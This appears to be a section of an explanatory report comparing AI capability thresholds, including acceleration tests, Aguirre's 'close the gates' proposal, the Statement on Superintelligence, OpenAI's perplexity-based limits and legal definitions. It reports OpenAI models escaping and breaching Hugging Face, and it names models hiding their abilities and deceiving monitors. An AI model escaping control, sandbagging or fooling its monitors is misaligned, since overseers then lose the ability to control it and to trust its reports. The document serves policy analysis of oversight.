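OpenAI's acceleration test is far harder to meet than Anthropic's. On Anthropic's scale, a normal year brings a ninefold gain and the threshold is 81-fold. A year at five times the normal rate, which is OpenAI's threshold, would bring a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. If "several months" in OpenAI's test means three, 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace will also have happened before anyone can confirm the crossing. The replacement test is meant to give earlier warning, but it depends on what "superhuman" means for a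 research scientist.

Google DeepMind's acceleration test has no numerical cutoff, which leaves more to the company's judgement. The company's October 2026 finding of no significant end-to-end acceleration would put it below the threshold.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI itself decides whether it has crossed the line. Before GPT-5.5's release, outside organisations tested the model's biological and cyberattack skills and its tendency to hide its abilities, but not its ability to improve AI. The paper also says that OpenAI never defined the safeguards that the critical level requires. Outside evaluators would help with the conflict of interest, but METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that they would not remove the uncertainty.

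Experts disagreed even about the threshold for cyberattack skills, which are easier to test than research ability. After OpenAI's models escaped and breached Hugging Face in July, some experts thought the company had crossed its critical threshold. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that if the attack did not count, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works". Another view was that crossing the threshold might require a model to find a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

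OpenAI later treated doubt as a reason to act, announcing that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September it concluded that the model had them. Acting on doubt resembles Anthropic's use of expectations, but "cannot rule out" is easier to apply because the company doesn't have to forecast anything. By then OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, which gives some idea of the resources needed to act on a threshold.

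### Closing the gates to AGI

Other people want lines at general levels of ability because they object to the kind of system that companies are trying to build. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments should "close the gates" to both AGI and superintelligence. The institute campaigns on risks from AI.

In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Aguirre defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A chess program has only high intelligence, and a chatbot that needs constant supervision lacks autonomy. Full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts. He adds that no human has this type of intelligence, and suggests imagining the ten most capable people one knows of as a single tireless worker. AGI in his sense is therefore close to a TED-AI and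 broader than a von Neumann-level AGI. He defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms even collective human expertise, and his minimum example is a large number of AGIs running at 100 times human speed.

Aguirre would allow systems that lack at least one of the three properties, which he calls "Tool AI". They could still be very capable, for example at designing drugs under supervision. He proposes four measures to keep companies on the permitted side:

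- Developers report the computing power they use to train and run AI.
- Governments cap both amounts, with help from security features built into AI chips.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties face strict liability, which means that they pay for harm even if they were not careless.
- The most dangerous systems face the heaviest regulation.

The cap on running AI matters for the threat from human-level systems because a rule about training could stop a company from making a smarter model, but would not stop it from running a million fast copies of one it already had.

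Aguirre's line fits both main threat models. It also covers people who misuse obedient AI, since he thinks AGI would concentrate power and make war more likely even if researchers solved alignment. But the world would have to give up most of what AI companies promise from AGI, at least until people understood how to control it. Someone who thinks human-level AI is fairly safe would consider that too much to give up.

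Determining when a system crosses the line would also be difficult. A system's autonomy depends partly on how people use it, so a customer could turn a permitted tool into an agent by connecting it to other software. Computing power is much easier to measure, but a cap on it weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a fixed cap would allow 27 times as much effective compute after three years.

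A threshold can also be easy to measure but almost irrelevant to danger. Aguirre mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion for OpenAI. A system could meet that definition by writing advertisements, without having dangerous abilities.

### Limits on superintelligence alone

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, targets only the higher threshold, superintelligence, which it describes as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for doing so and broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political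 strategist Steve Bannon.

The statement's narrower target probably made such a broad coalition possible, because people who want human-level AI to cure diseases could sign it. Ben could sign it because it would fully address most of his worries, but it would do little about Ana's.

The main difficulty with this line is that a prohibition on development has to take effect before a superintelligence exists, when there is no system to test. Regulators would have to predict which training runs might produce one. If AI could go from human level to superintelligence in a few months, regulators would probably have to stop development at or below human level to be safe, and the prohibition would then cover much of what Aguirre wants to ban.

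OpenAI has since proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for these limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

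OpenAI would measure progress with *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word fragment that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over N fragments is:

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity is 1 for a perfect predictor and 10 for a model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of 1 in 10. Calculating it takes little computing power, and outsiders could check the score if companies agreed on a secret set of texts. But it is a poor measure of ability relative to people, because language models already predict text far better than people do. It may also miss improvements that matter, since practice at long tasks or a better harness can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text.

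A test of whether people can still monitor a model is closer to the danger MIRI describes, though a model that had learned to deceive its monitors might appear to pass. Constantin also notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it.

### Definitions in law

The main AI laws do not use the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence". California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

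Companies use thresholds for specific abilities to show that they follow these laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, can match or exceed human performance in most domains, and could modify itself in ways that plausibly escape human control. The bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in a government testing programme before releasing them.

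The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the ones researchers use. A system only has to match people in most domains, so a von Neumann-level AGI that could rewrite its own software might legally count as a superintelligence. The condition about escaping control would also be hard to apply, because a court would have to decide whether a system could plausibly escape, and experts disagree about that.

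### What happens if people notice late

| Line | Threat model it fits | Can anyone measure the crossing? | If people notice late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattack skills | Mainly people who misuse AI | Fairly well, by testing the skill | The company can withdraw the model, unless others have a copy |
| Misaligned AI with extensive access | Takeover by human-level AI | Access is easy to measure, but intentions are not | The AI may already have influenced its successors |
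| Faster AI research | A short step to superintelligence | Roughly, and mostly afterwards | Less time remains to prepare than people think |
| Aguirre's AGI | Human-level AI, superintelligence and misuse | Computing power yes, autonomy only roughly | Much of the economy may already depend on it |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Not before somebody builds one | There may be no way back |
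| OpenAI's limits relative to people | Superintelligence | Perplexity yes, control much less so | People may be unable to tell what the model is doing |
| Computing power in law | No particular one | Yes, if developers report honestly | Dangerous models may escape the rules |

How early a threshold must be set depends on the pace of progress. Suppose people need three months to notice that a model has crossed it and six more to put safeguards in place. At the normal rate, the threshold should be at least nine months of progress before the danger begins. At double that rate, nine months bring 18 months of normal progress, and at five times, OpenAI's critical rate, they bring almost four years. A threshold that gave enough warning in 2024 could therefore give far too little during a fast takeoff, even if views about which ability is dangerous had not changed.

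Setting thresholds earlier would help, but companies would then need safeguards for systems that were probably still harmless, and might be tempted to relax those safeguards when nothing went wrong. As a compromise for AI research, Anthropic suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.
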